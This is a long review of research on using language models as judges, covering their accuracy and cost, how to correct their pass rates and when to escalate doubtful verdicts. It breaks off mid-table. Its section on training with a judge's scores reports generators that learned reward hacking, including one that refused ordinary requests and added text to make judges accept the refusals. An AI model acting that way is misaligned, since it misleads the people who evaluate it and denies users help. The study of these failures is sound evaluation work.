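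Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested judges that score one answer at a time against a rubric, which is closer to judging a single criterion. On two sets of human scores for answers in Indian languages, probes did no better than the judges' own scores. But the test could hardly have detected a benefit, because each set had only 80 human scores and the judges' own scores had almost no correlation with them. So although the result appears to contradict Xie and colleagues, it is weak evidence against them. It shows that a probe can't improve on a judge's scores when nothing in the judge's internal state tracks the labels, at least with so few examples, but leaves open what probes can do with yes/no criteria that the internal state partly tracks.

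How detailed the verdict must be also matters. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict DeepSeek-V3's ratings of answers to mathematics and science questions, with separate probes for five qualities, including logic, fluency and factual accuracy. The probes reached F1 scores of 80–90% when they only had to tell high ratings from low ones, but about 50–60% when they had to predict the exact rating from 1 to 5. Larger models didn't consistently give better probes. Li and colleagues argue that judging requires much less capability than writing, but they tested only how well the probes imitate another model's ratings, so DeepSeek-V3's mistakes about factual accuracy count as correct labels.

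### Cheap judges against human experts

The best evidence that an inexpensive judge can match people comes from criteria written by experts. For *PRBench*, lawyers and finance professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task and were told to make each one objective and self-contained. Two experts and three models then graded GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 of the tasks.

| Judge | Average kappa with the experts | Average macro-F1 with the experts |
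|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The models were only prompted. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the experts effectively tied, with the experts slightly behind on kappa and slightly ahead on macro-F1. The benchmark uses o4-mini because it was cheaper than GPT-4.1. But o4-mini, unlike GPT-4.1, reasons before it answers, so it isn't clearly the weaker model. Haiku, also from a vendor's cheap tier, did worse than both.

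The judges didn't need to be lawyers. One criterion, for example, deducts points if an answer discusses Section 355 of the US tax code where it is irrelevant. The expert who wrote the criterion had already decided that the section was irrelevant, so the judge only has to check whether the answer discusses it. PRBench follows the method of HealthBench, an OpenAI medical benchmark with criteria from physicians, and reports higher macro-F1 than HealthBench did, both for agreement between models and experts and for agreement among experts.

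*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on teaching second languages, found a similar tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 93.6% against human pass/fail verdicts, and the open model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.6 points higher. The two models agreed on 92.3% of the 326 criteria they both judged, with a kappa of 0.76. Most answers passed, so the high F1 scores are weak evidence of how well either judge catches failures.

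The cheaper models in these ties are still quite capable, and the ties don't extend to every narrow criterion. Judges' scores differed widely on the harder single-criterion cases that Pan and colleagues collected.

### A small judge trained on human scores

A much smaller model can also learn a human standard directly. In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) wrote 97 questions about pages on the Singapore Prison Service's website and had seven small models answer each one. Expert annotators gave every answer two sets of scores, from −2 to 2, on six qualities such as clarity, conciseness and accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to produce these scores and compared it with prompted GPT models. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several raters and counts large disagreements as worse than small ones.

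| Judge | Alpha with human scores |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned with altered copies of the examples | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned without them | 0.430–0.438 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.246 |
| GPT-5.2-chat, prompted | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.196 |

The top figure is probably too high, because the model may have trained on altered copies of its test items. Wang and Lee expanded a small dataset by copying the examples and rewording the instructions, reordering the parts of the prompt and dropping some words. Only then did they split the data into training and test sets. The versions trained without the copies avoid that problem and still agreed with people much more than the GPT models did.

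The test may also have been a poor measure of the GPT models' ability. Adding worked examples to the prompt, which should have helped, reduced GPT-4o's alpha to 0.010 and GPT-5.2-chat's to 0.047. Much of the scale depends on convention, such as how unclear an answer has to be to get −2 rather than −1. The fine-tuned model was trained on hundreds of examples of how these annotators used the scale, an advantage the GPT models didn't have. The result therefore doesn't show that a 1.7B model understands clarity or accuracy better than GPT-5.2 does.

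The same training also worked on a public dataset of short texts labeled by emotion. The small model matched 81.6% of the labels, compared with 51.8% for the best GPT model. Emotion labels also depend on convention, since annotators must distinguish feelings as close as annoyance and anger.

### One small model on different criteria

Several of these experiments use Qwen3-1.7B, so we can compare what it can do with different kinds of help. Two other studies only prompted it.

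*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 16 small judges a question, the correct answer and another model's answer, and asked whether the model's answer was right. A program supplied the correct verdicts, so the study measures how often the judges matched the truth. Qwen3-1.7B was right 84.1% of the time with a one-word verdict and 86.0% with reasoning. The best judge, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, reached 89.6%, and a 3.8-billion-parameter version reached 88.2%. The smallest models did much worse. Llama-3.2-1B was right 43.2% of the time with one-word verdicts.

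These accuracies overstate judging ability because most of the answers were correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two generators solved 95% and 82% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would score about 89%. The study also didn't include a frontier judge for comparison on this task.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B labelled 784 of its own answers as correct, wrong or a refusal. Its labels matched Claude Opus 4.7's on all 30 answers that both labelled, but 30 answers are too few to rule out a disagreement rate of up to 10%. A research tool built on Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled all 784 answers and agreed with Qwen at a kappa of 0.78. The tool was consistently stricter than Qwen, perhaps because Qwen was grading itself.

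| What Qwen3-1.7B had to decide | Help it received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does this answer agree with the correct one? | The correct answer | 84–86% correct |
| Does this science answer meet the criterion? | None | 59% agreement with GPT-4o |
| Does this science answer meet the criterion? | A probe trained on GPT-4o's verdicts | 84% agreement on familiar kinds of answers, about 65% on new ones |
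| How good is this answer on six qualities? | Fine-tuning on human scores | More agreement with people than prompted GPT models had |

The percentages come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable, but the differences are large. The small model needed no training when it was given the correct answer. Otherwise, it accepted almost everything and needed examples to learn what GPT-4o or the human annotators would accept.

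A reference answer also doesn't make a small judge good at grading in general. Laddha and colleagues had the same judges rate 80 conversations from 1 to 5 for overall quality and compared their ratings with those of two much larger models. Phi-4, the best at checking answers, ranked ninth, with a rank correlation of 0.21. The best small judge, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason, reached only 0.57. A developer who tests a small judge on one criterion therefore learns little about how it will do on another.

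Training can teach a small judge a standard, but it is much less likely to supply missing knowledge. On JudgeBench, probes trained on correct labels barely improved on the judges' verdicts. If a model can't tell whether a proof is valid, its internal state may contain nothing for a probe to find. A criterion like that needs a model strong enough to work out the answer itself, unless someone supplies the answer or decisive evidence.

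## What happens when the judged models change or are trained on the judge's scores

Developers often test a judge once, on a fixed set of answers, and then keep using it. The test result can go out of date when new generators write answers unlike those in the test, or when a generator trained on the judge's scores learns to write answers that the judge overrates.

### New generators

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well fine-tuned judges grade answers from new models. They sorted nine open models by how often each solved competition mathematics problems. Four mostly older models solved 17–26%, and five mostly newer ones solved 42–50%. In each test, the judge saw a right and a wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one.

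The researchers fine-tuned three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) as judges, using example judgments by GPT-4o. They used three training methods and trained each of the nine combinations of model and method twice, once on older models' answers and once on newer models' answers. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Comparison | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
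| Judge trained on older answers: newer answers vs older ones | −3.6 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Newer answers: judge trained on newer answers vs judge trained on older ones | +4.1 | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Older answers: judge trained on newer answers vs judge trained on older ones | −1.1 | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| New answers to unseen questions vs new answers to training questions | −4.9 | −10.2 to +0.6 |

Most of the loss in the first row probably comes from the judges' unfamiliarity with newer models' answers, rather than from those answers being harder to judge. Judges generally catch fewer of a strong generator's errors, but in eight of the nine combinations, judges trained on newer answers did better on newer answers than on older ones.

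The judges lost even more accuracy on unseen questions than on responses from new generators, and the largest judge usually lost the most. Perhaps the judges had partly memorised the answers to their training questions. A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training set will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new ones.

Retraining from scratch isn't always necessary. With one of the methods, the researchers took judges trained on older answers and trained them further on newer ones. On newer answers, Ministral-8B gained all of the 4.3 points it would have gained from retraining from scratch, Mistral-24B gained 3.7 of 4.4 points, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.7 of 7.0. On older answers, all three stayed within two points of their original accuracy.

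Singh and colleagues tested judges of overall correctness, so we can only infer what their results mean for judges of a single criterion. A judge that counts bullet points or compares an answer with a reference should stay accurate as the judged models change, because the evidence it needs is in the text it is given, whichever model wrote the answer. A broad judge can more easily rely on habits of style that went with quality in older models but no longer do.

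But a small judge trained on one criterion can learn shortcuts that work only on answers from familiar models. The probe that Xie and colleagues trained agreed with GPT-4o much less often on answers from two new models. Fixed criteria can also miss new kinds of faults. A rubric written when models invented citations might not penalise a real citation that doesn't support the claim, while a broad judge might catch the problem.

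### Training on a judge's scores

In a one-off measurement, the judge has no influence on the generator's answers. If the judge always accepts one unusual kind of wrong answer, and that kind makes up 1% of the test set, the mistake lowers the judge's accuracy by one percentage point. But if a developer then trains a generator on the judge's verdicts, every answer of that kind gets full reward, so the generator writes more of them, and they may eventually make up most of its output. Researchers call this reward hacking.

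In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own judgments, made without reference answers. The model wrote four answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and then judged them. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 test problems had risen from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct had stayed at about 20%.

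When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy hardly changed. So the inflation came from training on the verdicts rather than from the training method.

The accuracy is so low because Zhou turned off the model's extended reasoning and made it answer in a restrictive format. This makes the setting artificial, but a simple formula shows why it matters. If a share a of the answers is correct, the judge overstates accuracy by

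(1 − TNR) × (1 − a) − (1 − TPR) × a

A judge can overstate a generator's accuracy, a, by at most 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. At 20% accuracy, the limit was 80 points, and the judge overstated accuracy by about 74. With reasoning on, the generator was right 84% of the time before training, and the judge overstated its accuracy by only about 9 points after training. A generator that is often wrong therefore has the most room to exploit a judge.

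The new errors also got past judges that had played no part in the training. The share of wrong answers that Qwen3-14B accepted rose from 57% to 77%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 48% to 57%. In one run, 55% of the wrong answers got through even when Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all had to accept them.

Zhou's judge did much better when it had to write its own answer before using the one it was judging. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt told it to recompute the solution. A similar instruction didn't help Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers, which often skipped it, but Zhou's judge wrote the right answer 97% of the time.

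The method depends on a judge that can solve the problem. In a programming test, the method made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Zhou also trained the generator on rewards from a judge that solved each mathematics problem without seeing the generator's answer. This prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy stayed about the same.

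### Does a stronger judge solve the problem?

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained generators with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the same kind of mathematics problems, in 12 pairings with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. No pairing raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points at any stage, but the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With OLMo-2-1B as the judge, the smaller generator's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while acceptance rose from 62% to 100%. When Wang trained on correct answers instead, the larger generator gained 5.4 points and the smaller one showed no clear gain.

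Better judges kept more of their ability to reject wrong answers. With the smaller generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B eventually lost 98% of its initial ability, Qwen2.5-3B lost 82% and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37%. Size did not predict the loss well across model families, since Llama-3.1-8B lost 67% and OLMo-2-7B lost 85%. Even Qwen2.5-7B accepted an answer that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

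These judges were small and gave one-word verdicts, but the same pattern appears in larger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class quickly learned to exploit a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and did so faster when the judge was made even weaker. Adding a second model that criticised the answers for the judge largely prevented this.

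Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are safer. The tasks were general requests with no answer key, so the researchers used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores. They then trained three generators on the Qwen3 judges' scores and had the reference judge score the generators' answers.

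Most generators trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the top training score of 9, but their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell sharply. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. With 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned, the reference scores kept rising too.

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set did not predict this difference. The table compares five of the judges by their Krippendorff's alpha with the reference judge.

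| Judge | Alpha on the fixed test | Did generators trained on it end with high reference scores? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given a rubric | 0.897 | No |
| 8B, taught the reference judge's reasoning | 0.893 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, but not taught the reference judge's | 0.860 | No |
| 4B, taught the reference judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Yes |

The high reference scores were also false. The researchers read over a hundred answers from a Llama-3.1-8B generator trained on the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that led judges to treat the refusal as correct. The reference judge still scored these answers highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against the tactic. GPT-4.1, as the judge of a public creative-writing benchmark, was misled too, preferring this generator's answers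 to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

With the other judges, the reference score fell as the training score rose, which at least gave a warning, but with the reasoning judges both scores rose while the answers became useless. Perhaps judges that had learned the reference judge's reasoning also picked up its weaknesses, so the same bad answers got high scores from both.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite ranking in creative writing. Reasoning judges agreed more with the reference judge on a fixed test at every size, but generators trained with judges that answered directly were rated higher in seven of eight comparisons. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the generator.

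The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In both, the more successful judges worked the same way as the reference judge, which reasoned in Liu and colleagues' experiment and answered directly in Raychev and colleagues'. The rankings may partly reflect that resemblance rather than the quality of the answers. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, the generators trained with direct judges won only 42. The stories also lost variety despite the high ratings. In one case, 94% of the stories from a highly rated generator began with the same line.

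### Training on narrow criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using one of two judges to check each answer against a list of criteria. The weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, had agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, had agreed with the panel on 92% of each.

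At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the criteria the judge had just started marking as met were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, most often accepting answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion or that were on topic but didn't make the required point.

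Correct verdicts on every criterion wouldn't have been enough either. After training with gpt-oss-120b on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it didn't. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers had become more complete (+1.1) but less accurate (−0.9) and much less concise (−2.9). About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. The panel's three members were models, so their preference could be wrong, but they all agreed on the direction of these changes.

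None of these studies directly compares how exposed narrow and broad judges are to reward hacking, so any answer is again partly inference. A precise criterion with visible evidence gives the generator less to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) follows this principle by having programs check criteria where possible and showing the judge only the context it needs. But a generator can also learn to exploit a criterion that never changes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that once a generator finds a shortcut to satisfying a criterion, every later training step reinforces that shortcut. It proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each step.

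A narrow judge is probably safest as a reward when a program could almost do the grading and other criteria cover what the judge ignores. If used alone, even a perfect judge of one criterion would reward a generator for neglecting everything else.

### Measuring with a judge and training on it

A judge used as a reward needs some accuracy on a fixed test, since a judge that can't tell good answers from bad can't teach the generator anything useful. Above that minimum, a more accurate judge isn't always a better reward. Raychev and colleagues saved one judge at several stages of its training, and the version with 79% accuracy produced a better generator than a later one with 82%. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges had similar benchmark scores, but the generator trained with one kept improving while the generator trained with the other collapsed.

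One reason is that an accuracy score counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors do no harm in training and a few help. The spread of a judge's scores also matters, which may be why Xie and colleagues' 1.7B probe worked better as a reward than their more accurate 8B probe.

Using a judge to pick the best of several answers can also exploit the judge's errors, but usually less than training does. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicts how well a judge selects answers, while results in training also depend on whether the judge and generator come from the same model lineage. But selection can still fail badly. When Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B choose among its own programs, increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 widened the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points,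 and the chosen programs passed their tests hardly more often.

A developer who measures a model only once can tolerate the judge's errors, and can even correct for them if the judge's TPR and TNR are known and stay the same. Training a model on the judge's scores changes these rates. In Zhou's experiment, the TPR stayed at about 96% but the TNR fell from 35% to 9%, so a correction based on the original rates would have been badly wrong.

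A judge used as a reward therefore needs repeated checks on the generator's latest answers, against labels from a source that isn't used for the reward. The training score can't replace these checks. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o mini, the training score rose almost to the end, but the generator's performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

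## How to decide when a weak judge's verdict is enough

A developer who has collected labels to check a weak judge can also use them to correct the pass rate the judge reports. The developer can also use them to decide which of the judge's verdicts to accept and which to escalate to a stronger judge or a person.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a cheap judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People label a sample, and their labels show that the judge accepts 95% of good answers (TPR) and rejects 60% of bad ones (TNR). The 80% must then include many bad answers. The observed pass rate depends only on the TPR, the TNR and the true share of good answers, so we can solve for the true share:

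true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Here that is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the formula for model judges, together with a confidence interval.

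The denominator is Youden's J, so the correction becomes unstable when J is small. With a J of 0.55, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 1.8-point error in the corrected rate. If TPR and TNR are both 0.55, J is 0.10 and the same error becomes 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the confidence interval can widen sharply when J is small. When J is zero, the formula fails because the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists better-than-random judging among the correction's assumptions.

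A small labelled sample adds its own uncertainty. If people label 200 of the answers, only about 55 will be bad, and if the TNR measured on those 55 is 0.60, the true TNR could easily be 0.47 or 0.73. That uncertainty alone puts the true pass rate anywhere from 64% to 78%. Estimating the pass rate directly from the 200 human labels would be more precise, giving a range of roughly 67% to 79%. So if the labelled answers are a random sample of the ones being measured, correcting the judge's pass rate adds nothing to what the labels already show.

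It is more useful when a developer reuses one set of labels for later batches or for several generators. For a fresh random sample, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an alternative called PPI++:

estimate = people's pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

If people accept 75% of the sample, and the judge accepts 82% of the sample and 80% of the rest, then with λ = 0.5 the estimate is 75% minus half of the judge's two-point difference, or 74%. The method chooses the λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is about the same as the people's result.

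Reusing labels requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, which is doubtful when the generator changes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. GPT-5.4 judged whether the two points in each pair, taken from different reviewers of scientific papers, were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Their confidence intervals account for uncertainty in the two rates, but not for the possibility that the rates differ between the labelled pairs and the larger set.

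The correction can also fail when events are rare. At those error rates, GPT-5.4 would call about 3.2% of dissimilar pairs similar, so if it called only 3% of all pairs similar, the corrected rate would be slightly negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that a negative value is meaningless. In practice, getting one indicates that either the true rate is too low for this judge to measure or the measured error rates are wrong.

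A reported failure rate of zero can be misleading, because it could mean either that the generator never fails or that the judge misses every failure. Only independent labels can show which is true. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of AI agents that handle transactions and found that the judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault.

Even a good correction applies only to the total. In the example with 10,000 answers, the judge accepted 8,000, of which about 1,090 are bad, but the formula can't identify which ones.

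### Escalating the uncertain cases

A developer can find the doubtful verdicts only if the judge returns a score as well as a decision. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out how best to use such a score when a stronger, more expensive check is available, in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. They assume that the score is a calibrated probability, so that 90% of the answers that score 0.9, for example, are correct. They prove that the best policy then has two thresholds. The system accepts answers above the upper one, rejects answers below the lower one and sends the rest to the stronger check.

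Suppose a calibrated judge scores 1,000 answers as follows.

| Answers | Score | Action | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.97 | Accept | 18 |
| 250 | 0.50 | Send to the strong judge | 0, if the strong judge is right |
| 150 | 0.05 | Reject | 7.5 |

The strong judge reads a quarter of the answers, and about 26 errors remain. Accepting or rejecting the middle group without a second check would add 125 errors.

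Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. About 71% of these 1,000 answers are correct, so a judge that gave every answer a score of 0.71 would be perfectly calibrated. But its scores wouldn't separate correct answers from wrong ones, so the developer would have to either accept all 1,000, including about 290 wrong ones, or send them all to the strong judge. Kiyani and colleagues call the missing property sharpness, which is how often the scores are close to 0 or 1.

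The thresholds depend on what mistakes cost. If a strong check costs e, a wrong acceptance costs a and a wrong rejection costs r, then the cheapest policy is to

- accept when the score is above 1 − e/a
- reject when the score is below e/r
- escalate in between

With costs of 1, 20 and 10, the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.10, which give the actions in the table. If a wrong acceptance costs 50, the upper threshold rises to 0.98 and the strong judge must also read the group of 600. So the same weak judge can be good enough to sort support tickets but not to approve medical advice.

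Real scores are often badly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed a method that doesn't assume calibration. The developer sets limits on the share of wrong answers the system accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. When a strong check finds a wrong answer that scored above the upper threshold, the method raises that threshold. If the wrong answer scored below it, the method lowers the threshold slightly. It adjusts the lower threshold in a similar way.

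The method also sends a small random share of the high- and low-scoring answers to the strong check. Without these checks, if the weak judge began giving high scores to bad answers, the system would accept them all without detecting the errors. Fewer random checks save money, but the error rates then take longer to settle near their limits.

In one test, a model solved Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. With a strong check on every step, it solved 44.2%, using 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With the two-threshold method, it solved 43.1% using 2.87 strong checks, and with the weak check alone it solved 33.6%. The method saved less on the hardest set of mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less sharp. Accuracy there was 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% at 2.8 checks.

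The limits hold only on average over all answers. A system could accept 5% of wrong answers overall and still accept 30% of the wrong answers on one subject. The theory also assumes the strong check is always right, so the limits don't count the strong judge's own mistakes.

### A test with Jev

The decision model Jev returns probabilities, so it is a natural first judge for such a system. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort and treated Jev's highest probability as its confidence.

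| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (ordinary preferences) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| HaluEval (answers checked against evidence) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| JudgeBench (hard questions with known answers) | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| Fee per 1,000 judgments | $0.04 | $12.18 |
| Median time per judgment | 0.15 seconds | 1.89 seconds |

Jev graded about as well as GPT-6 when the judge could find the verdict directly in the text, but worse when it had to reason to reach one. The gap was largest on logic puzzles, where Jev scored 68.4% and GPT-6 scored 95.9%. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) found a similar split across languages. Jev was 2.6 points more accurate than GPT-6.1 at predicting which answers people prefer, but 6.5 points less accurate at checking answers to knowledge questions.

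Jev's confidence was a fairly good guide to where GPT-6 would grade more accurately. On the 3,744 items where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, Jev was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the other 1,106, Jev was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%.

Li, Miao and colleagues then fixed the thresholds in advance and tested escalation on 1,610 new pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and GPT-6 decided the 31% on which Jev was least confident. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. But the saving depends heavily on the task. On two other sets of pairs, where Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

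The comparison with GPT-6 also makes the method look better than it should. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, cost half as much as GPT-6 and was 1.1 points more accurate across the public test sets. A developer who used GPT-6 for everything could get most of the saving by switching to Sol, without building an escalation system. Using Sol as the second judge might well save more, but the headline figures don't cover that setup.

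A threshold that works on one task may not work on another. Temperature scaling, a standard method for improving calibration, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The best setting made Jev more confident on RewardBench and less confident on HaluEval and JudgeBench. On new items, the adjustment improved Jev's probabilities on HaluEval but made them worse on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

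A developer has to set the threshold with labels from their own task. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold that looked best on the sample carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Requiring the threshold to look good even at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval reduced that risk to about 5%.

Confidence is least useful when something misleads the judge. When the worse answer was more elaborately written, 7.9% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. On general prose without a source to check against, Jev agreed with human labels about errors only 53.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.91. GPT-5.4, the stronger judge, agreed 56.0% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96. Passing these cases to GPT-5.4 can't help, because Jev's confidence doesn't show where it is wrong and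 GPT-5.4 makes nearly as many errors.

### More votes and a stated criterion

Before paying for a second model, a developer can try to get better verdicts from the cheap one. Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, tested several ways to do this with three sizes of GPT-5.4. Each of 1,753 items had one good answer and three worse ones. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, once or several times, and succeeded only if the good answer's average score was higher than each of the other three.

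| Judge | 1 vote | 3 votes | 8 votes | Cost of 8 votes, relative to one from GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 74.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 65.4% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight votes from mini cost 1.2 times as much as one vote from the full model and were 7.5 points more accurate. Eight votes from nano were roughly as accurate as one vote from the full model, at less than half the cost. Extra votes are cheap because the provider charges only once for reading the answer.

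Much of the gain from extra votes may come from breaking ties. The full model produced 353 ties with one vote per answer and 77 with eight. Its accuracy rose by the equivalent of about 170 items, and the broken ties would account for all of that if about 60% of them went to the good answer. If so, extra votes would help much less when the judge must choose between two answers or say yes or no.

Lail also added a sentence to the prompt saying what mattered for that type of question, such as whether each step of the mathematics was valid. This cost almost nothing and raised the full model's single-vote accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. With the added sentence, eight votes from mini reached 81.5%, the same as eight votes from the full model without it. A developer with mixed traffic may not know the type of question in advance, and so may not know which sentence to add.

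Escalating from mini to the full model did not work well here. Lail used the spread of mini's eight scores to decide how many votes to request from the full model, on the theory that a wide spread signals a hard case. This reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the cost of a single full-model vote, which was less accurate and more expensive than eight votes from mini alone. Verdicts with a wide spread were only slightly more likely to be wrong (the correlation between spread and correctness was −0.13). A narrow spread doesn't rule out error either, because a judge can consistently give nearly the same wrong score.

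### Errors that all the votes share

We can think of a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + shared error + random error

The random error differs from vote to vote, so averaging reduces it. With eight independent votes, it falls to about 35% of its original size (1/√8). The shared error is the same in every vote, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

The same thing happens with yes/no verdicts. If a judge gives the right verdict on an item 60% of the time, a majority of nine votes will be right 73% of the time, but if the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right just 27% of the time. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely to win, even when that verdict is wrong. If GPT-4o misreads the puzzle about Alice and Bob's coloured balls in the same way each time, all eight votes will reject the right answer, and there will be no disagreement between them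 to suggest a mistake.

In Lail's results, a single vote from mini picked the same winner as eight votes from the full model on 65% of items. Eight votes from mini raised agreement to 79%, with most of the gain coming from the first few. More votes from mini would be unlikely to remove the disagreement on the remaining fifth or so of the items.

Different models should share fewer errors when they vote. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's verdict changed when the two answers it was comparing were swapped. When the answers differed clearly in quality, a panel of three weaker models was inconsistent on 11.6% of pairs, compared with 13.3% for its best member. When the answers were close in quality, the panel hardly helped, with 40.0% compared with 41.5% for its best member. Inconsistency fell by 16% when the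 judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair.

But different models can share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that three cheap language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses agreement between judges only to shortlist judges for an AI dental-hygiene coach, and proposes independent grading by experts as the final check.

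### Reasoning before the verdict

Letting a judge reason can remove some errors that voting can't, because the judge may work out something it would otherwise have guessed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on pairs from RewardBench, presenting each pair in both orders. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over four categories, and its compute relative to a direct verdict.

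| Method | Accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 79.1% | 1.0 |
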